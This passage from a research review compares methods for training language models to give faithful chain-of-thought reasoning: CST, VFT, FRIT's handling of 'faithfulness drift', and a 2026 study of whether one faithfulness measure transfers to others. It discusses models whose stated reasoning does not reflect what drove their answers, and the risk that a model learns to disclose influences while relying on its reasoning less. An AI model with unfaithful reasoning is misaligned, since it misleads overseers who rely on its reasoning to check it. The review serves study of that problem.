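CST's rewritten traces count as externally written, but the rewriter was an untrained copy of the model. It reused the model's own reasoning, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that didn't help predict the model's behaviour. The trial therefore doesn't test reasoning by an unrelated author, or edits that nobody checked against behaviour, which include most rewriting for readability or correctness.

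Who rewrites the reasoning may matter less than the check. When Hase and Potts had the simulator do the rewriting instead, the results hardly changed. Claude's edits also improved Llama's disclosure in the VFT experiment. But in both cases the editor started from the student's own reasoning, so neither experiment shows what would happen if a student were trained to disclose influences using traces written entirely by another model.

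A statement in such a trace, like "I would have answered yes without your remark", can be true of the teacher and false of the student, whereas "23 × 4 = 92" is correct whoever writes it. The statement can even become false of the same model during training, so a trace labelled faithful under the old weights may not be faithful under the new ones. *FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) calls this *faithfulness drift* and addresses it by making new training pairs before each of three rounds. CST also samples new traces every round.

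### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings the others

While CST and VFT train models to disclose what influenced their answers, Swaroop and colleagues trained models to make their answers depend on the stated reasoning. They replaced one reasoning step with an unrelated fact, let the model continue, and counted the step as important if the answer changed. They regenerated traces until every step was important, then used DPO to favour these traces over ones containing an irrelevant fact. The share of important steps rose from 63.2 to 66.6 percent for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, and by 1.5 points or less in the other five comparisons. A second measure, which changes a step but leaves the later ones in place, rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The two measures rose together, but they are closely related tests, and most of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

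Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of transfer more systematically in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each wrote 40 traces per question. The researchers scored every trace on one measure of faithfulness, trained each model by SFT on the best trace or by DPO on the best and worst, and then checked its scores on the other measures.

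Four of the measures alter the trace by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. A fifth compares the words in the question that matter for the trace with those that matter for the answer. The last, called parametric faithfulness, makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

Training on one of the four alterations improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on a science test and 51 of 72 on a logic test. If training had no effect on the other measures, about half the cases would improve by chance, so the transfer is modest. Some measures seem to conflict. Training a model to respond to added mistakes made it less stable under paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it became more sensitive to any change in the text. Training for parametric faithfulness transferred more reliably, improving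 the other measures in 47 of 55 cases, but computing that measure takes about 20 minutes per question on one graphics processor.

Although the model had written all the traces itself, SFT on the most faithful ones gave only about two-thirds of the average gain from DPO, which trains on the contrast between good and bad traces. SFT also sometimes reduced faithfulness.

Sun and colleagues deliberately left out the cue test because its results depend heavily on how a judge decides whether a model has acknowledged the cue. Their experiments can't show whether training a model to name a cue also makes its answers depend more on its reasoning. Neither Hase and Potts nor Turpin and colleagues measured this, so their results don't rule out that a model learned from the rewritten traces to disclose more while depending on its reasoning less.
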